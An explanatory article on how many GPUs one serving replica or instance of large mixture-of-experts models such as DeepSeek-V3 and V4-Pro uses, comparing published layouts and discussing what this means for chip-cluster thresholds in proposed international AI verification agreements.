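# How many chips one copy of a large AI model uses when it serves users, and what that means for cluster-size thresholds

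## How one copy of a model is spread over many chips

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training produces the weights, and serving, also called inference, uses them to respond to users' requests. Both run on accelerators, which are processors built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The largest models no longer fit on a single accelerator, so operators split each copy across a group of chips connected by very fast links.

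Large training runs also need fast links between many chips, and some proposals for international agreements on AI build on this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) discusses a rule under which a chip could exchange data at high speed with only a small number of others, for example 128, and only slowly with anything outside that "pod". Inspectors could then rule out that the pod is part of a large training run, while its owner could still use it to serve users. The rule assumes that serving needs fewer tightly connected chips than training. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading companies have built training clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips. It is less clear how many chips serving needs. Whether a cluster of dozens or hundreds of tightly connected chips can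 still count as a sign of training depends on how many chips serving one copy of a model takes, and on what counts as a copy.

### Prefill, decode and experts

The chips handle a request in two phases. In prefill, they process the whole prompt at once and produce the first token of the answer. In decode, they generate the remaining tokens one by one, each step building on the token before. For every token they have processed, the chips keep intermediate results called keys and values so that later steps don't have to recompute them. This store, called the KV cache, takes up memory until the request ends. Zhao and colleagues, engineers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, put its size at 70 KB per token for their DeepSeek-V3 model and 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For a hundred users with 32,000 tokens of context each, the cache would take up about 225 GB with DeepSeek-V3 and about 1,650 GB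 with the Llama model.

Prefill is limited by arithmetic speed, while decode spends most of its time reading weights and caches from memory. Meta (2025) aims to produce the first token within 350 milliseconds and each later token within 25 milliseconds. A long prompt that arrives during decoding can delay other users' answers, so operators often run the two phases on separate chips. *Should You Split Decode?* (Hadidi, 2026) describes this separation as standard industry practice. The prefill chips send the finished cache to the decode chips once per request.

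Many of the largest models also use a mixture-of-experts design, which affects how they are spread over chips. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which combines information across tokens and uses the KV cache, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In the mixture-of-experts design, the feed-forward part consists of many sub-networks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token at each layer. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 of these experts per layer and uses eight for each token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that each token activates only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. The chips still have to hold all 671 billion, nearly all of which belong to experts. *ExpertPlex* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts make up 95 to 98 percent of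 the parameters in three recent models.

### Four ways to divide the work

Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices inside each layer across chips. All the chips work on the same tokens, and in every layer they must combine their partial results before continuing. Meta found that this exchange can account for up to 30 percent of total latency. The exchange usually stays inside one server (a node, typically with eight accelerators), where the links are fastest.

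Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips, called a stage, a consecutive set of the model's layers. Each stage sends only its output, the activations, to the next stage. In training, gradients also travel back the other way, as OpenAI's *Techniques for training large neural networks* explains. Because the stages exchange little data, the links between them can be slower. However, some chips sit idle when there is too little work to keep every stage busy.

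Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips. At each mixture-of-experts layer, a chip sends a token's activations to the chips that hold the chosen experts ("dispatch") and collects the results ("combine"). Since any token may need any expert, every chip in the group may have to exchange data with every other chip. Nvidia's report on its model *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) identifies this all-to-all exchange as the dominant traffic between chips in serving. Mazurek and Schreiber (2025), in *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model*, estimate that it moves about nine times as much data as tensor parallelism would. But expert parallelism keeps each expert's matrices whole, which suits the hardware better than cutting them into very thin slices. Engineers write the number of chips in the group after the letters EP, so EP144 means experts are spread over 144 chips.

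Data parallelism gives different chips different requests or, in training, different examples. In its pure form, each chip or group of chips has its own copy of the whole model. Large mixture-of-experts deployments mostly use a mixed form, in which each chip keeps the full attention weights and the caches of its own requests, while the group shares one set of experts. The data-parallel chips in such a group are not independent copies of the model, because none can produce a token without the others.

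### Domain, replica and instance

Three different chip counts circulate in discussions of serving, and people often confuse them.

The scale-up domain is the set of chips that share the machine's fastest interconnect. The hardware determines its size, which is eight chips in an ordinary GPU server. Hadidi lists 72 chips for Nvidia's Rubin generation and 9,216 for Google's TPU v7. An operator can run many copies of a model inside one domain, so a large domain does not imply a large copy.

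A replica is one full working copy of the weights, together with the chips that hold it. It can be smaller than a scale-up domain or span many domains, using the slower network between them. When prefill and decode run on separate chips, each prefill unit and each decode unit normally holds all the weights, so each counts as a separate replica.

A serving instance consists of the prefill and decode units that pass model data to one another. While it runs, only requests and answers need to enter or leave it.

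DeepSeek's first published layout for V3 shows how much the chip count can depend on what is counted. The scale-up domain had 8 GPUs, a prefill replica had 32 and a decode replica had 320. The smallest serving instance combined one replica of each kind, for a total of 352 GPUs. A threshold of 100 chips would cover this installation only if it applied to the decode replica or the whole serving instance.

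Software partly determines which chips belong to one instance. *ELDR* (2026), a paper on request routing, describes the usual arrangement as a pool of prefill workers, a pool of decode workers, and a router that assigns each request one worker from each pool. If the router can pair any prefill worker in a data centre with any decode worker, all of them form a single instance, however little data passes between a given pair. An operator who restricts the pairings gets small instances from the same hardware, though this presumably makes the load harder to balance.

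Newer designs also make the boundary of a replica less clear. Hadidi examines systems that put attention on one pool of chips and the experts on another, so neither pool holds a whole model. For DeepSeek-V3, each generated token would then require 116 transfers between the pools, two for each of 58 layers. ByteDance reports running such a design in production on nearly 10,000 GPUs, but that figure covers the whole deployment, not one replica. Wu and colleagues propose *ExpertPlex*, in which prefill and decode share one set of experts but keep separate attention chips. In both designs, a replica has to include every pool used to process a token.

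### The memory floor

Dividing the size of a model's weights by the memory of one chip gives the minimum number of chips needed to hold a copy. DeepSeek-V3 stores most of its weights in FP8, a format that takes one byte per number, so they take up about 671 GB. Eight Nvidia H100s with 80 GB each have 640 GB in total, which is too little to hold the weights even before serving any users. Eight GPUs with 141 GB each, such as the H200, have 1,128 GB, leaving about 457 GB free.

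The weight format affects the number of chips needed as much as the choice of chip does. The model's weights would take up 1,342 GB at two bytes each and about 336 GB at four bits each. With 80 GB chips, the weights need at least 17 chips at two bytes, 9 in FP8 and 5 at four bits, not counting the KV cache. Operators usually add chips by the node, so they tend to use 16 chips where 9 would hold the weights.

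Only part of the 457 GB left over on the larger node adds capacity for users. vLLM (2025), the team behind a widely used open-source serving program, shows 34 GB free on each H200 with tensor parallelism across the node. Tensor parallelism cannot divide DeepSeek's compressed cache, so each of the eight chips has to keep its own copy. The node can therefore hold only as many tokens as one chip can, roughly 480,000, or fifteen requests of 32,000 tokens each. That might be enough for a small team, but it would be a very expensive way to run a public service.

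### Why operators go above the floor

Much of the reason lies in how thinly a mixture-of-experts model spreads its work. Reading an expert's weights out of memory takes the same time whether one token uses them or a hundred, so a cheap service needs many tokens per expert. In DeepSeek-V3 each token uses 8 of 256 routed experts. A batch of B tokens therefore gives each expert

B × 8/256 = B/32

tokens on average. With 32 tokens in the batch, the average is one. If the router chose experts evenly and at random, those 32 tokens would already touch about 64 percent of the experts in a layer, and 128 tokens would touch 98 percent. At that point the chips read almost the entire model in order to give each expert four tokens. In a dense model, one without experts, all 128 tokens would share every weight.

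How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* gives about 240 tokens as the batch size at which arithmetic, rather than memory access, starts to limit a TPU's speed. For each expert to receive 240 tokens, the whole batch must contain 7,680. A request normally contributes one token per decode step, so the operator would need 7,680 requests in progress at once. With 4,000 tokens of context each, their caches would fill about 2,160 GB, more than three times the size of the weights. Operators do not necessarily reach that batch size. DeepSeek's report says that the decode batch is usually no more than 256 tokens per expert and that memory access is still the bottleneck. Falling short does reduce performance, however. *Demystifying the Mixture of Experts Serving Tax* finds that mixture-of-experts models perform two to three times worse in serving than dense models with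 the same arithmetic per token.

A wider group also frees memory for those caches, because each chip holds fewer experts. Mazurek and Schreiber count 661 billion parameters in DeepSeek-V3's experts and about 10 GB of attention weights, which every data-parallel chip must keep in full. The table shows the memory left per GPU with FP8 weights, before subtracting working buffers and any duplicate experts.

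| GPUs sharing the experts | Expert weights per GPU | Left on an 80 GB GPU | Left on a 141 GB GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.6 GB | does not fit | 48 GB |
| 16 | 41.3 GB | 29 GB | 90 GB |
| 32 | 20.7 GB | 49 GB | 110 GB |
| 64 | 10.3 GB | 60 GB | 121 GB |
| 128 | 5.2 GB | 65 GB | 126 GB |
| 256 | 2.6 GB | 67 GB | 128 GB |

With 80 GB GPUs, going from 16 to 32 gives each GPU about 70 percent more room for caches, but going from 64 to 128 adds less than 10 percent, because beyond 64 GPUs the duplicated attention weights take more memory than the experts do. Memory alone is therefore a good reason to spread a model over a few dozen GPUs, but it gives little reason to use hundreds.

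Measurements on a larger model show the same pattern. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* reports tests of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on nodes of eight Nvidia H20 GPUs, using the 141 GB version for decode. With a context of one million tokens, a single node could hold one request at a time, and two nodes in a pipeline could hold four. With expert parallelism, doubling the group from 16 to 32 GPUs raised the limit from two such requests per GPU to four, which quadrupled the group's total from 32 to 128.

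Very long prompts can require many chips even when the model has no experts. Meta split the prefill of a million-token prompt for Llama 3 405B, a dense model, across 128 GPUs (16 nodes of eight) and finished in 77 seconds. It used context parallelism, in which each chip handles part of the prompt and the chips exchange keys, values or queries so that attention still covers the whole text.

### What pushes the number back down

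Links between nodes are slower than links inside them, by a factor of about four in the H800 servers that DeepSeek used, and a larger group of GPUs sends more of its traffic over the slower links. LMSYS found that groups of 16 GPUs produced roughly 4 to 20 percent more tokens per GPU than groups of 32 at two of the busier settings, but not at every load. It kept the 32-GPU layout where it needed room for long contexts.

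Uneven demand for experts also becomes a bigger problem as the group widens. Some experts are far more popular than others, and a layer cannot finish until the busiest chip has. Operators respond by duplicating the popular experts, which uses up some of the memory that the wide group had freed. Mazurek and Schreiber argue that balancing also gets harder as the group grows, because each chip holds fewer experts and differences in their popularity average out less. For prefill, LMSYS replaced expert parallelism with tensor parallelism across the eight GPUs of a node, which moves more data but avoids waiting for a chip with a popular expert. Decode may suffer less. *Demystifying the Mixture of Experts Serving Tax* reports that skewed demand can even help there, since the chips then have fewer different experts to read.

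Larger units are also harder to operate. Wu and colleagues point out that where chips relay data for one another, one failed chip can stall the entire unit. An operator whose units each have several hundred GPUs can also add or remove capacity only several hundred GPUs at a time, which makes it hard to match capacity to traffic that rises and falls during the day.

The minimum number of chips needed to hold one copy falls as weight formats shrink and chip memory grows. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need about 1,600 GB at one byte per weight, too much for a node of 141 GB GPUs, but with four-bit expert weights it runs on one such node. The same change left 1.7 times as much room for cached tokens in the 32-GPU layout and 4.5 times as much in the two-node pipeline. Hadidi lists 288 GB of memory for one Rubin package, so three packages could hold the FP8 weights of DeepSeek-V3. But models are also growing,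 and V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters as V3.

### Why training ties the copies together

The layouts described so far do not establish a single correct size for a replica, but each one limits the exchange of model data to a particular group of chips. Another replica or instance can serve other users without exchanging any model data with that group. In training, by contrast, the group includes every chip in the run.

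In data-parallel training, each copy of the model processes different examples and computes a gradient, the direction in which every weight should change. The copies must combine their gradients to remain identical. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* explains that with pure data parallelism, the forward pass, which turns input into predictions, needs no communication between copies, and the copies combine gradients during the backward pass at each step. Serving uses only forward passes, so copies serving users don't need to communicate and could be on different continents.

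DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs as one job, with 16 pipeline stages, experts spread over 64 GPUs, and data parallelism on top. For serving, the same GPUs would make five separate instances of 352 GPUs, with 288 left over, or 128 separate replicas of 16. A company that serves users with 100,000 chips does not need a 100,000-chip cluster to do so, although it may well build one so that it can switch the chips between serving and training. The relevant number for a rule about clusters is the size of the largest group of chips that has to exchange model data at high speed, which is far smaller than the fleet.

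The contrast is less clear for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and then learns from the ones that score well. *Prorsa* (2026) proposes separating prefill and decode for the generating part of such training, and describes large-scale expert parallelism as common there. A group of chips doing this work is structured like a serving instance, except that its output is used for training and it periodically needs new weights from the trainer. Cutting the fast links between groups would therefore stop ordinary gradient exchange, but might not stop a group from contributing to a training run. Scher and Thiergart also worry that progress in distributed training may let small clusters combine into a useful large run.

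## Serving DeepSeek's models on 320, 144 and 16 GPUs

DeepSeek described one way of serving V3 in December 2024 and another about two months later. Because the weights are public, engineers elsewhere have also published layouts for the model. Decode replicas in DeepSeek's layouts and these others range from 16 to 320 GPUs. All of them used ordinary nodes with a scale-up domain of eight GPUs, so domain size does not explain the difference.

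### The first plan: one expert per GPU

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a layout that uses H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. A prefill unit has four nodes, or 32 GPUs. In each layer, every GPU holds 8 of the 256 routed experts plus a duplicate of one heavily used expert, so the unit holds 32 duplicates. DeepSeek uses load statistics gathered in service to choose which experts to duplicate, and updates the choice periodically, for example every ten minutes.

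The decode unit has 40 nodes, or 320 GPUs. Of these, 256 hold one routed expert each, and the other 64 hold duplicates and copies of the shared expert. DeepSeek treats the shared expert as a ninth expert selected for every token, so tokens travel to it over the network as they do to any other expert. For attention, the GPUs form 80 groups of four. Each group splits the attention weights across its GPUs by tensor parallelism and handles its own requests.

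With one expert per GPU, each GPU reads as few expert weights per step as it can without splitting an expert. But this makes the minimum deployment unit for decoding very large. DeepSeek puts it at 320 GPUs, so an operator who outgrew the first unit would have to add another 320.

### The production layout: two experts per GPU

In early 2025 DeepSeek disclosed how it was running V3 and R1, a reasoning model with V3's architecture and size. The prefill unit still had 32 GPUs, but the decode unit had shrunk to 18 nodes, or 144 GPUs. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the disclosure, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper mainly about Huawei's own chips, gives the same two sizes.

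Both units carried 32 duplicates on top of the 256 routed experts, which makes 288 experts to place in each layer:

288 / 32 = 9 per GPU in prefill

288 / 144 = 2 per GPU in decode

Every GPU also had its own copy of the shared expert, so no token had to cross the network to reach it. DeepSeek did not say why it made the decode unit smaller. The extra expert would have used little memory, since one V3 expert takes up about 2.6 GB across all layers and an H800 has 80 GB.

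One prefill unit and one decode unit now came to 176 GPUs, half of the 352 in the earlier plan. The real mix had more prefill in it. Over 24 hours at the end of February 2025, the service took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion. A node handled about 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill, counting those whose caches DeepSeek had already stored on disk, or about 14,800 output tokens per second in decode. These figures imply the following average node counts:

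prefill: 608 billion / (86,400 s × 73,700) ≈ 95 nodes

decode: 168 billion / (86,400 s × 14,800) ≈ 131 nodes

The sum is very close to the average of 226.75 nodes that DeepSeek gave for the whole fleet. It corresponds to about 24 prefill units and a little over 7 decode units, or roughly three prefill units per decode unit, so a balanced serving instance would have had about 250 GPUs. It would have needed more if caches had not covered 56 percent of the input tokens.

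DeepSeek has not said whether every prefill unit could pass caches to every decode unit. If they could, V3 or R1 had an instance of more than 900 GPUs, because the two models shared a fleet that averaged 1,814 GPUs.

In the same statistics, users received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so a node producing 14,800 tokens per second must have had about 700 requests in progress, and a decode unit about 12,700. With even routing, each expert would get about 400 tokens per step. DeepSeek splits the batch in two and computes on one half while the other is in transit, so each expert would process about 200 tokens at once. A unit of 16 GPUs with the same number of requests per GPU would have only about 1,400 requests, and each expert would get 44 tokens per step before the split.

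### The serving fleet and the training cluster

DeepSeek's serving fleet was about as large as the cluster that trained the model. The training cluster had 2,048 H800s (256 nodes). The fleet for V3 and R1 together peaked at 2,224 GPUs (278 nodes), 9 percent more than the training cluster, and averaged 1,814 GPUs, 11 percent fewer. A threshold that counted all the chips on a site would almost certainly treat the fleet and the training cluster the same way.

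According to Atlas Cloud, DeepSeek used all its nodes for serving during the busy daytime hours and moved some of them to research and training at night. An inspector could therefore have found the same node answering users' questions at noon and running a training job at midnight.

The width of the expert-parallel group would also have misled the inspector. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes spreading each layer's experts across 64 GPUs on eight nodes during training. The decode group was 2.25 times as wide in production, at 144 GPUs, and five times as wide in the original plan, at 320. Only the prefill group was narrower, at 32 GPUs.

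Training can use a smaller group of GPUs because it processes far more tokens at once. If each of the 64 GPUs processes one sequence of 4,096 tokens, the group has 262,144 tokens, and each expert receives 8,192 of them on average. Decode processes only about one token per request at each step, so an expert needs requests from many GPUs to receive even a few hundred tokens.

Training and serving differ much more in the total number of GPUs that have to work together. One training pipeline had 16 stages of 64 GPUs each, or 1,024 GPUs, and the cluster ran two of these pipelines as a single job. A decode unit of 144 GPUs would have needed more than two years to supply the 2.788 million GPU-hours that V3's training took.

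### Half the decode unit on H100s

In May 2025 the developers of SGLang, an open-source serving program, used 12 nodes of eight H100s to try to match DeepSeek's performance. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes their prefill unit of 32 GPUs and decode unit of 72. The team tested the two phases separately, each time assuming that the other phase had unlimited resources. The headline figure of 96 GPUs is the size of the test cluster. A working instance with one full unit of each kind would have needed 104.

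The duplicates made the 72-GPU group possible by raising the number of experts from 256 to 288, which puts four on each GPU. The original 256 divide evenly only among groups whose size is a power of two, such as 64 or 128.

In prefill, the system processed 57,674 tokens per second per node with 1,000-token prompts and 50,302 with 4,000-token prompts. In decode, it produced 22,282 tokens per second per node with 2,000-token prompts, or about 2,800 per GPU. The per-node decode rate is well above DeepSeek's production figure of 14,800, but DeepSeek's users had an average of 4,989 tokens in their caches, and their traffic was harder to serve than a benchmark's.

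A better comparison is with a test profile that DeepSeek published, in which 16 nodes (128 GPUs) produced 18,598 tokens per second each at a context of 4,096 tokens. LMSYS reached 17,373 per node on nine nodes (72 GPUs) at a similar context length, only 6.6 percent less. However, the LMSYS figure is partly simulated. DeepSeek's system used multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts an extra token at each step and then checks it. The SGLang team imitated this with dummy computations and assumed that 70 percent of the drafts would pass. If the imitation is fair, going from 128 GPUs to 72 reduced throughput per GPU only slightly. The team also found that its expert computations ran 25 percent slower than DeepSeek's, possibly because each GPU had more experts to read.

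The comparison with smaller groups is harder to interpret because the systems differed in more than size. The 72-GPU decode unit produced 5.2 times as many tokens per node as a baseline of independent 16-GPU replicas, but the baseline also used tensor parallelism for the experts, did not separate prefill from decode, and lacked several software improvements. The team attributes much of the gain to batches four times as large, which a wider group allows. Load balancing alone improved decode throughput by a factor of 2.54, but the team knew the distribution of expert demand in advance in that test, and a live service would have to predict it.

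The system was also slow for individual users. The first token took two to five seconds, and each later token took about 100 milliseconds, roughly twice as long as in DeepSeek's own service.

Later software raised throughput further. The vLLM project reported 2,200 tokens per second per GPU on a multi-node H200 cluster in December 2025, up from about 1,500 in earlier benchmarks. With that improvement, an operator needs about a third fewer replicas for the same traffic. But a per-GPU rate does not show how many GPUs should share a set of experts.

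vLLM's description of how the group operates is more useful here. All the GPUs have to go through the layers in step. A GPU that has no requests of its own still runs dummy passes so that the others can continue, and a single long prompt can hold up the whole group. In this respect a decode replica of 72 or 144 GPUs works like one large machine.

### Sixteen GPUs on a weaker chip

Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company behind Alipay, serves R1 in much smaller units. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a production system with 8 GPUs per prefill replica and 16 per decode replica. Ant runs two prefill replicas for each decode replica, so a serving instance has 32 GPUs. It sells three levels of service with different speed guarantees and uses the same 16-GPU decode unit for all of them. It puts fewer requests on each GPU to give faster answers, with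 12 at the fastest level and 48 at the slowest.

Much of the difference comes from Ant's use of the H20, which Nvidia designed for China under US export controls. Each H20 in this system has 96 GB of memory, so a single node can hold the whole model, which a node of 80 GB H800s cannot. The H20 is also much slower at arithmetic, performing 296 trillion FP8 operations per second compared with 1,979 trillion for the H800, but it reads its memory slightly faster.

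Weak arithmetic makes large batches less valuable. With FP8 weights, each byte read from memory is one weight, and each token needs two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. If C is the chip's arithmetic speed and M its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck once an expert has about

C / (2M)

tokens to process. This is about 295 tokens for the H800 and only 37 for the H20. Since each token uses 8 of 256 experts, the whole batch has to be 32 times larger, or roughly 9,400 tokens on H800s and 1,200 on H20s. At Ant's slowest level, 16 GPUs with 48 requests each have 768 requests in progress, and each contributes two tokens per step because the system drafts one ahead. That makes 1,536 tokens. The small unit already has enough work to keep its chips busy, at least by this rough calculation from peak speeds.

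The network is another reason to use a small group of GPUs. Ant's H20 nodes have half the network bandwidth of the H800 nodes in the paper's comparison but more than twice the NVLink bandwidth inside the node, so sending a token to another node is relatively slow. With even routing, a group of N GPUs keeps 8/N of its expert traffic inside the node. This matches Zhang and colleagues' figures of about 50 percent for 16 GPUs and 25 percent for 32. For DeepSeek's 144 GPUs, the share would be less than 6 percent.

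In their measurements, a group of 32 GPUs produced more tokens per GPU than a group of 16 up to about 16 requests per GPU, and fewer above that. With 8 requests per GPU, the group of 32 produced 293 tokens per second per GPU and the group of 16 produced 278. With 32 requests, the figures were 585 and 675. Ant's fastest service level has 12 requests per GPU, where a group of 32 should do slightly better, but the company uses groups of 16 there too. Zhang and colleagues also prefer small groups because a failed GPU then interrupts fewer users, which may have justified losing a few percent of throughput.

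### A larger model on the same number of GPUs

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026, is a good test of whether larger models use larger replicas. It has 1.6 trillion parameters and 384 routed experts per layer. Engineers from Ant Group and the SGLang community have served it on H20s, again with decode units of 16 or 32 GPUs.

For users who need fast answers, the engineers compared one node with two. The single-node profile (TP8) splits every layer across eight GPUs. The two-node profile (PP2-TP8) places half of the layers on each node and splits each layer across that node's eight GPUs. The single node is faster because no data passes between nodes. With only one request to serve, it generated 183 to 271 tokens per second, compared with 150 to 174 for the two-node profile.

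The single node has very little room for caches, though. The weights take up about 960 GB, according to vLLM's deployment guide *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Spread over eight 141 GB GPUs, they leave about 21 GB free per GPU, some of which is needed for working buffers. Spread over sixteen, they leave about 81 GB per GPU, and each node stores the caches for only half of the layers. The two-node profile could serve 16 requests at once with 256,000 tokens of context each, or 8 with 512,000. LMSYS recommends the two-node profile for actual service and keeps the single node for benchmarking speed.

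With expert parallelism, the same 16 GPUs have room for more million-token requests than they do with the pipeline, but each user gets about 53 tokens per second instead of about 80.

Groups of 16 GPUs had 3.6 to 20 percent higher throughput per GPU than groups of 32 in tests with 16 or 32 requests per GPU, at the context lengths that LMSYS chose to plot. With 8 requests per GPU and 4,000 tokens of context, the 32-GPU group was about 5 percent ahead. Its larger capacity gave it a much bigger lead at very long contexts. When each group held as many million-token requests as it could, the 32-GPU group produced 177 tokens per second per GPU, about 65 percent more than the 16-GPU group's 107.

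Prefill units also came in two sizes, a two-node pipeline with 16 GPUs and a four-node pipeline with 32. For a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the smaller unit produced the first token in 0.57 seconds and the larger in 0.69 seconds, because a short prompt does not keep a long pipeline full. For a prompt of one million tokens, the smaller unit took 79 seconds and the larger took 44.

The table compares these layouts. All figures are GPU counts except those in the experts column, and "at least" allows for duplicates.

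| Layout | Model and chip | Prefill replica | Decode replica | Routed experts per decode GPU | Smallest serving instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, December 2024 | V3, H800 | 32 | 320 | 1 | 352 |
| DeepSeek, February 2025 | V3 and R1, H800 | 32 | 144 | 2 | 176 |
| SGLang test, May 2025 | V3, H100 | 32 | 72 | 4 | 104 |
| Ant Group, September 2025 | R1, H20 | 8 | 16 | at least 16 | 24 (32 as deployed) |
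| Ant Group and SGLang, 2026 | V4-Pro, H20 | 16 or 32 | 16 or 32 | at least 24 or 12 | 32 |

The decode column is not evidence of a steady decline, because the last two rows come from a chip suited to small groups, and a different company chose the group sizes. Those rows do show that a larger model does not always need a larger replica, since V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters as R1 but runs on the same kind of chip in units of similar size.

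Layouts on newer chips also vary widely in size. vLLM runs V4-Pro on a single node of eight B200s or B300s, a setup it offers for testing and prototyping. Nvidia points to V4 deployments with separate prefill and decode that scale to more than 100 GPUs. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* lists a benchmark of V4.1 Flash, a smaller and newer model, on one of Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack systems. The whole serving instance used eight GPUs, split into two prefill replicas of two GPUs each and one decode replica of four.

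### How much bandwidth expert parallelism needs

The H20 results depend on how much the links between nodes slow the work down. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report on the new models, gives a rule for when they need not. A chip can do the arithmetic for some experts while it exchanges tokens for others, so the exchange adds no time if the arithmetic takes at least as long.

The rule follows from counting both for one token and one expert. Let h be the number of values that represent a token and d the inner width of the expert. An expert in V4 has three weight matrices with h × d weights each, and each weight takes two operations, so the arithmetic comes to 6hd operations. The token travels to the expert at one byte per value and the result comes back at two, so the network carries 3h bytes. If C is the chip's peak arithmetic speed and B its bandwidth to other chips, the exchange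 stays hidden when

C/B ≤ 6hd / 3h = 2d

In V4-Pro, d is 3,072, so the limit is 6,144 operations per byte. One gigabyte per second of bandwidth is therefore enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. DeepSeek advises chip designers that bandwidth beyond this point brings diminishing returns.

By this rule, an H800 would need about 320 GB/s to run V4-Pro at full speed, but its share of the node's network cards is only 50 GB/s. An H20 would need about 48 GB/s, and its share is 25 GB/s. In a 16-GPU group, about half of each H20's traffic stays inside the node, so the network has to carry only about 24 GB/s per GPU, just under the limit. In a 32-GPU group, it would have to carry about 36 GB/s per GPU. If the nodes in the V4-Pro tests had the same network cards as Ant's earlier nodes, this would help explain why the 16-GPU group did better under heavy load.

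In practice, decode can often run with less bandwidth than the rule requires. The rule assumes that the chips compute at peak speed, but during decode they spend much of their time waiting for memory, and data can also move over the network during that time.

The rule does not include the number of GPUs. A larger group of GPUs needs more network bandwidth only because more of its traffic leaves the node. A machine with fast links among more than eight chips, such as Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, largely removes this extra need.

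DeepSeek built the idea into its software by dividing the experts into small waves, so a chip can start on one wave while the tokens for the next are still arriving. On Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, the software ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as versions that did not combine communication and arithmetic in this way. It ran up to 1.96 times as fast on work with small batches, such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

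### DeepSeek's own layout for V4

DeepSeek does not appear to have disclosed how many GPUs it uses for a V4 replica. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the serving software as largely inherited from V3, with changes to how it manages caches. It does not give the sizes of the prefill or decode units.

V4-Pro's design would allow DeepSeek to serve a copy on very different numbers of GPUs. If DeepSeek kept two routed experts on each decode GPU, the model's 384 experts would need at least 192 GPUs, and more with duplicates. But DeepSeek has less need to spread the experts so thinly. A V4-Pro expert has one and a half times as many parameters as a V3 expert, yet takes up less memory because its weights use four bits instead of eight. At a context of one million tokens, the KV cache is also a tenth as large as that of V3.2, the previous model. DeepSeek could use the saved memory to serve V4-Pro in smaller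 units than V3, or keep the units large and fit more users into each.

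## Nvidia's 72-GPU racks and the smaller groups that run inside them

DeepSeek's 144-GPU decode unit ran on nodes of eight GPUs, so most of its expert traffic crossed the slower network between nodes. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and its successor, the GB300 NVL72, expand the scale-up domain from eight GPUs to 72. Each rack has 18 nodes of four GPUs, and switches inside the rack connect every GPU to every other over NVLink, Nvidia's fastest interconnect.

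### Bandwidth inside the rack and out of it

*GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, a benchmark report from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives each GPU's bandwidth inside the rack as 900 GB/s in each direction, 18 times the 50 GB/s it has outside the rack. Nvidia's figures are twice as large because the company adds the two directions together, as SemiAnalysis points out elsewhere. Counted that way, the 72 GPUs have a combined bandwidth of about 130 TB/s inside the rack.

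Expert parallelism benefits from this more than other ways of dividing a model because every mixture-of-experts layer needs two all-to-all exchanges. Under DeepSeek's rule for V4-Pro, 1 GB/s of bandwidth is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. Each GPU in either rack can perform 5,000 trillion FP8 operations per second, so it would need about 814 GB/s to run the experts at full speed. NVLink provides slightly more than that, while the network outside the rack would support only about 6 percent of peak speed. Four-bit arithmetic is two to three times as fast on these chips and would need more bandwidth than NVLink has, but decode rarely comes near peak speed.

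Wide expert-parallel groups are possible without Nvidia's rack, as DeepSeek's 144-GPU decode unit on ordinary nodes shows, but the rack makes them faster and simpler to run. DeepSeek's unit is a counterexample to Nvidia's *Scaling Large MoE Models with Wide Expert Parallelism*, which argues that large-scale expert parallelism would be impractical without the rack's bandwidth, and to SemiAnalysis, which writes that wide groups require that bandwidth.

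The rack also has far more memory than one copy of a model needs. A GB200 rack has 192 GB per GPU, or about 13.8 TB in total, and a GB300 rack has 288 GB per GPU, or about 20.7 TB. According to Nvidia, the files of the 0813 version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro total about 832 GiB, or 893 GB. A GB200 rack would fit 15 copies of the weights and a GB300 rack would fit 23, with little room left for caches.

### Decode groups of 48 and 64 GPUs

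The SGLang developers tested DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model on a GB200 rack in June 2025. According to LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP*, they had 14 of the rack's 18 nodes and used 12 (48 GPUs) for decode, apparently as a single replica, and 2 (8 GPUs) for prefill. With 2,000-token prompts, each decode GPU produced 7,583 tokens per second, 2.7 times as many as in the team's earlier test on H100s.

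Eight prefill GPUs could hardly have kept 48 decode GPUs supplied, and the team used a special slow-down function to fill the decode side with requests. The result therefore measures only decode. For a full rack, LMSYS suggests 6 nodes (24 GPUs) for prefill and 12 nodes (48 GPUs) for decode, which would make a serving instance of 72 GPUs.

LMSYS attributes the factor of 2.7 to faster memory, faster arithmetic and room for larger batches as well as to the larger scale-up domain, so the figure doesn't show how much the domain alone helped. The rack's links did simplify the software, because the team could turn off the batch splitting it had used on H100s to hide network delays. The decode group shrank from 72 H100s to 48 GB200s, although the scale-up domain was nine times as large.

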